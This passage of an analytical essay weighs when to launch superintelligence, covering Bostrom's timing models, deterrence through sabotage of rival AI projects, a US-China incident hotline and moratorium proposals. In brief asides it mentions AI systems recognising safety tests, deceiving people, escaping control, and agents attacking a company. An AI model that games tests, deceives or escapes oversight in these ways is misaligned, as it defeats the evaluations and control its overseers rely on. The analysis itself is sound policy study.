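| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The 31-year figure corrects a misprint in the original.) Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety work is slow but still useful. If the work goes quickly, people don't need to wait long, and if it achieves nothing, they gain nothing by waiting. The exception is a risk so high that they should never launch.

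Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in three steps. With safety work cutting the risk by 10% a year, the best delays are:

| Version of the model | Risk today 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People discount the future at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
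| People also dislike gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting makes distant centuries worth less, so people have less reason to launch early. If life after the launch would be better, people lose more by waiting. In the last version, doubling the amount of life a person can expect multiplies its value by only 1.67, so people would refuse a coin toss between twice as much life and immediate death, as most people probably would. But if the risk of extinction started at 50%, even these cautious people would launch once it fell to 21%.

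Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that 2.5% of people die every year. In a world of 8.2 billion, that would be about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 he cites. Real death rates are low for most people now and rise as they age. Using the actual rate of about 0.76% a year in the same formula raises the best delay in the 20% case from eight months to about 11 years. The correction is smaller when the model includes discounting and a better life after launch, but it still raises the best delay from none to about two and a half years.

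### A pause at the end

Bostrom expects safety work to progress moderately until a system capable of superintelligence exists, then rapidly for a short period because researchers can study the system itself and get its help. He calls this burst a "safety windfall". In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year from then on.

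Bostrom supposes that the system is five years away and that safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until it arrives. If launching today would carry a 20% risk, people should pause for about nine months once they have the system. At 50% they should pause for 1.3 years, and at 80% for 2.2 years. They would also gain by getting the system sooner. If they could choose both dates in the 20% case, the best choice would be to get the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

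The case for a late pause is stronger than the case for these particular lengths. Delays of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in his results because he assumes that safety work slows down at those points. If it slowed down on a different schedule, the best pause lengths would be different.

The pause also has to be possible, and leads between companies are so short that one could rarely wait 1.3 years without losing its place. The world might also become more dangerous during the pause, for instance if other advanced AI helps people make biological weapons. If the ordinary death rate doubled, the nine-month pause would shrink to less than four months. A medical breakthrough that didn't need superintelligence would lengthen the pause, because people who expect to live longer can wait longer.

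In another version, the finished system's risk is unknown and could be anything from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes 80% of the time.

Even tests this poor are worth having. In the five-year scenario, they raise the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15% to 17%, but people still benefit overall because they spend less time waiting for systems that are already fairly safe. The gains would be smaller if systems could recognise a test, which the model doesn't account for.

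### Who loses most from a delay

The best date for a launch depends on how soon a person would otherwise die. The next table applies Bostrom's formula to five rounded, illustrative death rates, assuming safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. The last column gives the highest extinction risk at which an immediate launch would maximise each person's expected life.

| Person | Chance of dying within a year | Highest risk for an immediate launch |
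|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill patient | 50% | 87% |
| Frail 85-year-old | 10% | 50% |
| 65-year-old | 1.5% | 12% |
| World average | 0.76% | 6% |
| Healthy 20-year-old in a rich country | 0.07% | 0% |

The 20-year-old already has the death rate that a successful launch would bring, so she loses almost nothing by waiting until she is older, but the patient may die before the launch. No date suits both, and whoever picks it decides which of them bears more of the risk.

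Bostrom thinks poor people should also prefer an earlier launch. They have less to lose if it fails and more to gain from an age of abundance, and they tend to die sooner. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in average remaining years but doesn't close it. A *prioritarian*, someone who gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, would therefore launch sooner than someone who weighs everyone equally.

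Bostrom considers the view that people have had their full share of life by about 70, and accepts that on this view humanity should wait much longer. But he suspects that people find extra years unappealing because they associate old age with illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

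### Who would get the medicine, and when

The case for hurrying on behalf of the old, sick and poor depends on them receiving the treatments. In the model, everyone's death rate drops on the day of a successful launch. Yet Bostrom expects medicines from slightly weaker AI to need long clinical trials, and then more time to reach enough people to change world death rates. A superintelligence might speed this up, but somebody would still have to test, make and deliver treatments for billions of people.

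If that took ten years, the seriously ill patient in the table would have about a one in a thousand chance of living to receive treatment, and the 85-year-old would have about a one in three chance at best. Both would face the full risk of the launch on the first day. Launching a year earlier would still save lives, because the treatments would arrive a year earlier. But it would save people who would otherwise have died just before the treatments reached them, and many of them are healthy now.

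Money matters as well as time. Combination drugs made HIV a manageable disease in rich countries from 1996, but a decade later most Africans who needed the drugs still weren't getting them. Generic versions eventually brought the price down enormously, and treatments designed by AI might spread faster if they were cheap to copy.

An average life expectancy hides how unevenly the benefits are shared. Suppose only a tenth of the world's people ever received the treatments. Average remaining life after a successful launch would be 176 years, and by that measure a 77% risk of extinction would be worth taking. But nine in ten people would face that risk and gain no extra years. If only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires benefited, the highest acceptable risk would be about one in 80,000, and everyone else would still bear it without benefiting.

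Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the country that leads in AI might benefit more than others, but he sets aside the question of who benefits. That omission weakens his claim about the poor more than his claim about the old. Old people in rich countries could expect to be among the first to benefit. Poor people would gain from an early launch only if the benefits were shared with them, which nobody has promised to do.

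### A gamble for everyone or certain death for most

After Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, one reader pointed to a footnote in which he says his extinction probability can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The launch-or-never model therefore treats a 97% chance of death for everybody as equal to the certain death of 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. The reader expected almost everyone to find the second option horrible.

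Bostrom replied that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. The simple model shows only that life expectancy rises under its assumptions, and his later models include some of what it omits. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. The second offer also leaves people with very unequal outcomes, which many people object to even when everyone had the same chance beforehand.

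These distinctions are reasonable, but the paper's first table is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", which encourages the reading he rejects. The objection also applies to the later models. The reader pointed out that if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date in the basic timing model comes when the risk is still 32%. Anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer the second offer, because its survivors could have children, while the first offer would probably end humanity.

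### Nobody asked the patient

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Someone who launches a superintelligence risks everyone's life, while a patient who chooses surgery risks only his own. Häggström accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and proposes requiring consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000.

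Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, argued on LessWrong that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world they can understand, or simply the world's survival. Bostrom replied that an analysis of the risks can still help whoever ends up deciding for humanity, just as it can help a patient who makes the final decision. He also argued that concern for relatives can favor either delay or speed, since grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want an early launch for their parents' sake.

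That answers the objection that the calculation is useless, but it doesn't give anyone the right to act on it. A few company executives could launch a system after a calculation like this one, and billions of people who would have refused the gamble would share the risk. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. This doesn't reassure Häggström, who worries about what policymakers and AI executives will do with the paper.

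### Is 1,400 years plausible?

The argument depends on a huge extension of life. When readers called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that it somewhat was, and said he had picked it to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is quite high. He added that in his fuller models, even a lifespan of a billion years wouldn't always justify an immediate launch. With a 3% discount rate and safety work that cuts the risk by 10% a year, people should wait if the risk is above 34%, however large the benefit.

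The best delay is much longer, though, if superintelligence extends life by less. If it raised remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the best delay in the 20% case would be about 11 years instead of eight months, even with the model's inflated death rate.

Other readers asked why people need superintelligence when ordinary medical research, perhaps with help from weaker AI, might lengthen lives at far less risk. Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify a longer wait, but noted that it has been slow so far. He models what people should do if a medical breakthrough comes, without estimating how likely one is. A 30-year-old who expects one within 40 years has much less reason to risk building superintelligence now.

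### Astronomical waste

The largest omission is everyone who hasn't been born. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* begins with the number of people who could live if humanity settled other stars. Our local supercluster of galaxies has roughly 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives.

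Bostrom concluded from this that reducing risk should take priority over developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he reasoned that cutting *existential risk*, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

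For people alive today, reducing the risk by the same percentage point is worth much less. One per cent of 8.2 billion people is 82 million, about as many as die of all causes in 16 months. If every death counts equally and a launch would prevent those ordinary deaths, people alive today should accept a delay of at most about 16 months for that reduction.

The two papers are consistent. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone who counts only existing people, or people who will exist anyway, would have to weigh the danger of extinction against the danger of dying of old age first. The 2026 paper weighs these dangers. He had also planned to include the impersonal view, but left it out because the paper was already long, and said he might never get to it.

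Critics think Bostrom can't set future generations aside so easily. One argued on LessWrong that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to risk humanity's future for a slim chance of immortality. The critic also argued that governments do care about future people, since they plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Almost any politician, the critic said, would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to have a happy life. Bostrom replied that governments still come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all the people who might ever exist, and often leave future generations with large debts. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct on its own, but that it may be one part of a more plausible morality.

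Both descriptions of governments seem right. Most people probably care a good deal about future generations, though less than about their own families, which puts them somewhere between the positions in Bostrom's two papers.

### Between the two views

Another LessWrong reader tested a view of this kind by assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from eight months to 11 years. Expected life falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 6%. All the launch dates for Bostrom's basic timing model moved back by at least four years, including those that had called for no delay. (If safety work achieves nothing, of course, the extra wait is wasted.)

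A modest concern for the future has such a large effect because, near the best date, the benefits and harms of waiting a little longer almost balance for people alive today. Even a small extra weight on survival can therefore change the decision.

Someone who cares mainly about future generations still wouldn't wait 10 million years. That figure is the most a one-point reduction in risk could be worth, and a much shorter wait might achieve more. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that compares the one-off risk of launching superintelligence with the risk that something else destroys humanity first. If future generations outweigh everything else, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

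h / (h + r)

where h is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes and r is again the rate of safety progress. Suppose h is 0.02%, an invented figure. With the risk starting at 20% and falling by a tenth each year, humanity should wait about 44 years, until the risk is down to 0.2%.

At today's death rate, about 2.7 billion people would die during those 44 years, many of them from diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured. The delay would harm them to protect people who don't yet exist and can do nothing for them in return. If humanity launches superintelligence after eight months instead, future generations bear most of the risk and have no vote in the decision. The calculation also assumes that the world could sustain a delay for decades and then end it, but Bostrom worries that a halt might become permanent.

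### Growth against extinction

People might accept some risk for faster economic growth as well as for longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, the economist who later estimated how much to spend on AI safety, considers a planner who can use AI to speed up growth, but with a constant yearly risk of extinction while the AI runs. The planner has to choose how many years to run it, and the answer depends heavily on how quickly people stop benefiting from extra income.

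How long a planner should run a risky AI depends heavily on how much happiness extra consumption adds as people get richer. In a hypothetical example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and at today's income people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of happiness, the planner should run the AI for 40 years. By then people would be about 55 times as rich, but humanity would have run a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much happiness as the one before, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%, because further consumption would add too little happiness to justify the risk.

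Longer lives change this result, as they do in Bostrom's paper. When Jones assumes that AI reduces deaths as well as raising incomes, the total extinction risk worth taking becomes much larger. Extra income means less and less to people as they get richer, but an extra year of healthy life may still be worth a great deal.

The planner's choice also hides disagreements between rich and poor. In the version of the example where every doubling of income adds the same happiness, someone with a tenth of the average income would want to run the AI for 63 years, at a 47% risk of extinction, while someone with ten times the average would stop after 17 years, at a 16% risk. The poorer person would accept the higher risk only if her own income grew as fast as everyone else's.

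## Preventive action against a rival's AI project

The calculations for humanity assume a single decision-maker who can pick a launch date. A government that fears a rival's AI project can't pick its launch date, but may be able to stop it. *Preventive action* is sabotage, attack or coercion against a rival's AI project before the project becomes dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that great powers would probably resort to preventive action, and that fear of it could hold them all back.

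### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival's highly capable AI endangers a state whether the rival loses control of it or uses it to dominate. The state therefore has a reason to disable the project first. If every government expects its rivals to do this, none has much to gain by trying for a monopoly. They call this standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could retaliate.

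| Step | What a state does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | It watches its rival's projects. | Dangerous projects look different from ordinary ones, early enough for someone to act. |
| Warning | It tells the rival which projects it won't tolerate and how it would respond. | The rival understands the warning, believes it, and expects to be left alone if it complies. |
| Limited disruption | It interferes covertly with a project that goes too far. | The project loses a useful amount of time, and the rival doesn't take the interference for the start of a war. |
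| Escalation | It interferes openly and finally attacks the data centres. | The rival gives up before the two countries are fighting about more than AI. |

The three want states to make mistakes rarer and less deadly by announcing these steps in advance, opening their data centres to some outside scrutiny and building them far from cities.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, divides the argument for deterrence into a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is that China would expect to be left almost powerless if only the United States had superintelligence, so China would sabotage the American project or threaten to, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The recommendation is that both countries should develop AI slowly together while the threat of sabotage remains. Someone can accept the prediction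 and still reject the recommendation.

### How often a warning would be right

Suppose 2% of suspected projects are near a decisive breakthrough, and an intelligence agency flags 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 suspected projects, 20 are dangerous and the agency flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 18 of the 116 flagged projects, or about 15.5%, are dangerous. A minister who has heard that the agency catches nine out of ten dangerous projects might easily assume that 90% of flagged projects are dangerous.

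Flags are often wrong because most suspected projects are harmless. For a flag to be right half the time, the agency could wrongly flag no more than 1.8% of the harmless projects. The initial estimate of how many projects are dangerous matters just as much. If 10% of suspected projects were dangerous instead of 2%, a flag would be right 50% of the time with no change in the agency's accuracy. Two advisers who trust the agency equally can therefore disagree about whether to attack if they start from different estimates.

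A second source with the same accuracy would raise the probability that the project is dangerous from 15.5% to 62%, and a third would raise it to 94%, but only if the sources make their mistakes independently. If all three repeat one informant's story, the probability stays at 15.5%. A government that waits for three independent sources to agree will miss 27% of the dangerous projects.

Agencies also review the same projects repeatedly, which makes false alarms more likely. If an agency reviews a harmless project every three months for five years, with an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging it each time, there is an 88% chance that it will flag the project at least once. This is a problem for the people near the data centre and also for deterrence, because a country that expects to be attacked even if it obeys the warning has little reason to obey.

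By the earlier formula, a precaution that costs c, works with probability e and guards against a loss L is worth taking when the probability of the threat is at least c / (e × L). At a probability of 15.5%, attacking a flagged project makes sense only if e × L is at least 6.4 times c. If the attack has a one in four chance of stopping the project for good, L has to be at least about 26 times c.

### Who pays for a mistaken attack

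When a government attacks a harmless project, the target country's people are harmed first. Some may die, and others lose the services the data centre provided, which could include hospital records or bank payments. Customers in uninvolved countries may depend on the same machines. If the target retaliates, the attacker's own citizens are in danger too, and a war between nuclear powers would threaten everyone.

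If the government holds back and the threat is real, its country may lose its independence. Whether the rest of the world also suffers depends on what the rival's AI does. Invented figures can show how much this matters, with F as the harm from a mistaken attack and M as the loss that a justified attack would prevent.

| Scope | What happens if nobody stops a real threat | F | M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
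| Attacking country | The rival dominates it | $0.5 trillion | $10 trillion | 4.8% |
| World | The rival dominates that country but harms nobody else | $5 trillion | $10 trillion | 33% |
| World | The AI escapes control and harms everyone | $5 trillion | $100 trillion | 4.8% |

At 15.5%, the government would attack to avoid being dominated, even though the world as a whole would be better off if it didn't. Most of the harm from a mistaken attack falls on foreigners, so governments may lean towards false alarms here, unlike companies deciding whether to release a model.

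In the last row, attacking is better for the world too. But a government that attacks because superintelligence might escape anyone's control contradicts itself if it keeps building its own. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore includes limits on AI development at home in its regime.

### What the law of self-defence allows

The United Nations Charter forbids countries to use or threaten force against each other. The main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and, under Article 51, self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if using force would be illegal, threatening to use it would be illegal too. A state that announced it would bomb a rival's data centres could therefore break the law by making the announcement.

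Many lawyers accept that a country may strike first when an attack is about to happen. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". His words are the usual source for two requirements: the attack must be about to happen (*imminence*), and nothing short of force would stop it (*necessity*). The force must also be proportionate.

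Neither imminence nor necessity has a set probability threshold, but a 15.5% chance that a project is near a breakthrough would be very weak evidence of an imminent attack. Even if the breakthrough were certain, its owner might never attack anyone. Force also isn't necessary as long as inspections or talks might still settle the matter.

Some governments and lawyers read imminence more loosely and ask whether a country is about to lose its last chance to defend itself. This reading fits the fear behind MAIM that a country might have no defence left once its rival had superintelligence. But any country losing ground to a rival could make the same argument. China could use it today to justify action against American data centres, since American companies are ahead.

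The Security Council considered a similar case in 1981, after Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak nuclear reactor. Israel said it had acted to stop Iraq from building atomic bombs. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack and said Iraq was entitled to redress. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later concluded that the bombing pushed Iraq into a secret and more determined weapons programme. If she is right, preventive action can help create the threat it is meant to remove.

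Covert sabotage that does little damage may not count as a use of force, although it can still violate the target's sovereignty. Courts and the target's own public also have difficulty judging an operation that neither government admits to.

### Iraq in 2003

American intelligence agencies reported in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Their own investigators later found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

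The agencies had treated weak reports as if they confirmed one another. Much of the evidence for mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. Saddam Hussein added to the confusion by staying vague about his weapons, partly to frighten Iran. An AI company that hints at secret breakthroughs to impress investors could similarly mislead a foreign government.

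The people who chose to invade Iraq in 2003 suffered little of the harm. Iraq Body Count, a project that tracks reported deaths, has documented roughly 200,000 civilians killed by violence since the invasion. Nearly 4,500 American service members died. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a UN commission made it pay $52.4 billion to the victims, but nobody set up a similar commission for the victims of the 2003 invasion.

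UN inspectors returned to Iraq four months before the war, carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles. Inspections gave the governments a less destructive way than war to test their suspicions, but they cut them short. This is the most useful part of the comparison for AI, because a government could also ask for access to a rival's project before attacking it.

We can't infer from Iraq how likely an AI threat is, or from one false alarm how often intelligence agencies are wrong. The agencies had made the opposite mistake before the 1991 Gulf War, after which inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than outsiders had realised. The consequences of acting on a false alarm would also differ. Disabling a data centre would probably kill far fewer people than invading and occupying a country, but China or the United States could retaliate with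 nuclear weapons, which Iraq couldn't do.

### Criticisms and replies

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear red line, which exists because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Progress towards superintelligence is gradual. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are most worried about "intelligence recursion", their term for recursive self-improvement without human help. But companies have already handed part of their research to AI, so governments would have to agree on how much automation is too much and find a way to measure it from abroad.

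The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the three admit. A rival could run a better algorithm in an old data centre without any visible change. MIRI adds that sabotage might not hold a rival back for long, and that leaders may not behave predictably when the stakes are enormous and uncertain.

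In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics by arguing that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. In their view, states would be tempted to sabotage a rival's project even without a doctrine, so the practical task is to add measures that make the situation more stable. MIRI agrees that states won't wait passively, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether MAIM would make the situation safer.

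More openness would reduce false alarms. If inspections cut the share of harmless projects wrongly flagged from 10% to 1%, the chance that a flagged project is dangerous would rise from 15.5% to 65%. But countries willing to allow such inspections might also be willing to sign a treaty, and a treaty would also need some means of enforcement.

Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects, but a weaker case that they can do so safely. They propose escalating when sabotage is too weak to stop a project. Each further step is more likely to stop the project and also more likely to start a war. The threat of escalation will deter a rival that believes it, but a rival that thinks it is a bluff may carry on until one side has to back down.

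### The hotline for AI incidents

The safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 is much less ambitious. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese text, in which the two sides agree to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

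The White House published the American text slightly earlier, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). As quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), it makes almost the same commitment but refers to "SI incidents", because Trump prefers the term super intelligence to AI. Neither passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

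The channel could prevent false alarms in which a government mistakes an accident for an attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that AI-enabled cyber incidents could easily look like deliberate escalation when great powers already distrust each other. Suppose American agents did to a Chinese company what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. A prompt call explaining that nobody had ordered the attack might stop Beijing from retaliating if it believed the explanation.

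Judging whether a secret project is near a breakthrough is a different problem, and neither government has said the channel is for that. It could still help if officials used it to ask questions. Suppose honest officials can explain away 80% of the harmless projects the agency flagged, and deceptive ones can explain away 30% of the dangerous projects. Among the projects still under suspicion, 39% would be dangerous, up from 15.5%. Attackers would spare about 78 of the 98 harmless projects, but also about 5 of the 18 dangerous ones. If liars were as convincing as honest officials, the agency would learn nothing by asking.

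*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel for shared dangers such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and loss of control. Officials would use it regularly for technical exchanges so that it works in an emergency, and would handle hostile acts by either state through other channels. Excluding hostile acts would make the channel easier to keep open, but officials often won't know at first whether an incident was hostile. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also want the two governments to make a habit of talking before they need to.

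Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, drawing on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea. China suspended those talks in August 2022 to protest against Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and it could do the same to an AI dialogue. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An article on the website China-US Focus cites problems with earlier crisis channels as a reason to doubt the value of an AI hotline.

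US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants a channel for the US and Chinese governments to alert each other quickly to serious incidents involving their own countries' models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

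## Moratoria: who pays if a halt is unnecessary, and who pays without one

A government that fears a rival's AI project could also propose that everyone stop, including itself. Nobody would have to attack a data centre as long as everyone complied. But if the danger turned out to be small, people everywhere would have gone without better AI unnecessarily.

### The six-month pause of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez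 Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The letter eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to the EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*.

The labs were supposed to spend the six months writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit, while governments set up regulators for AI. No major lab paused. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, complained that the letter missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk launched a competing company, xAI, within four months.

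The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 was a false alarm if the danger was that the next models would cause a catastrophe. No lab released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in the following six months, and the stronger models of 2024 did no catastrophic harm either. But the signatories also feared that governments would be unprepared for later models, and that fear has proved more accurate. The United States still has no federal AI regulator, though Congress hasn't created one in more than three years, so it probably wouldn't have done so during a six-month pause.

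Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers couldn't have used the time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. Fixing their alignment problems felt to him like trying to "study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the action threshold, a pause in 2023 would have sacrificed about as much as one now but prevented much less harm.

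Next year's models will always teach researchers more than this year's, so this argument for delaying a pause can justify waiting until it's too late. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, objects to plans that put off a pause until AI matches humans, because by then companies would have more revenue to lose and more people would have the chips and algorithms to carry on in secret. A pause in 2023 might have taught researchers little about alignment, but it might have given governments practice at verifying a pause when fewer people had a reason to cheat.

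### Whether failed warnings cost later ones their credibility

A mistaken warning can do harm years later if it makes people ignore a correct one. Suppose a listener is 80% sure that an expert is careful, meaning that the expert warns about 90% of real threats and 10% of harmless ones. Otherwise the expert is an alarmist who warns about everything. If the listener thinks a threat is 10% likely, a warning raises that estimate to 27%. After one false alarm, the listener is only 29% sure that the expert is careful, and a warning about another threat that seems 10% likely raises the estimate to just 13%. A listener who acts on threats that are at least 20% likely would have acted on the first warning but will ignore the second. This harms the people the second warning could have protected, who may have had nothing to do with the first.

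Evidence from tornado warnings is mixed on whether people behave this way. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes kill 12% to 29% more people where the local false-alarm rate is one standard deviation higher. But a decade later JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. Many didn't know their county's actual false-alarm rate, and it didn't predict whether they took shelter.

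For AI, there is little evidence beyond anecdote. In 2019 OpenAI, where several of Anthropic's founders then worked, at first withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model because it feared misuse. After Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option to pause, the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) was unsure whether to take this seriously from people who had worried about a model that now seems "quaint".

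The same blogger observed that a pause would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in. Scientific American reported similar suspicions, prompted by Anthropic's filing for its share offering days before. A company with a perfect record of warnings could face that suspicion too, so not all distrust of AI warnings comes from past mistakes. Most Americans now think AI is developing too fast, so the 2023 letter doesn't seem to have made the public dismiss such warnings.

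### What the main proposals would stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a worldwide treaty to impose a halt. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that countries should enforce this limit with military force if necessary. They want to use the halt to enhance human intelligence so that researchers can work out how to make superintelligence safe. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, expects most versions of this plan to take more than a decade, as he writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

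Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator has rules in place. Anyone who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill, which hasn't become law, would also direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office.

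*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence very broadly, to include any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale arguably fit this definition, so the ban could take away tools that people use at work today.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project's Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together, so that neither has to worry about the other cutting corners. Member countries would also limit the growth of robots and computing power to fourfold each year.

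Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes the much smaller step of making the 60 to 90-day waiting period a legal requirement. A company could sell a new model during the wait but couldn't use it to build better ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Lifland estimated that this would delay the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He recommends a longer wait, and his colleagues have suggested nine months.

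| Proposal | Who must stop | For how long | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Anyone in the world who trains advanced AI | No fixed term, probably decades | Researchers learn how to build superintelligence safely |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Anyone developing advanced AI in the United States | The pause has no fixed term, and the ban on superintelligence is permanent | A working regulator ends the pause, but only a new law could end the ban |
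| Plan A | AI developers in the United States, China and partner countries | Until about 2040 for superintelligence | The members become confident that it is safe, or the deal collapses |
| Waiting period | Frontier companies in the United States, and only in their use of new models for AI research | 60–90 days for each model | The time runs out, unless an agency extends it |

### Who would lose

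| Proposal | Who loses if the danger was overestimated | Who loses without it if the danger was real |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Patients everywhere, poorer countries short of doctors and teachers, investors in chips and data centres, and small labs with more than eight chips | Everyone alive, and future generations |
| Sanders–Casar bill | American AI companies, their staff and investors, and the small firms and patients who depend on models the ban covers | Everyone, including foreigners who can't vote for Congress |
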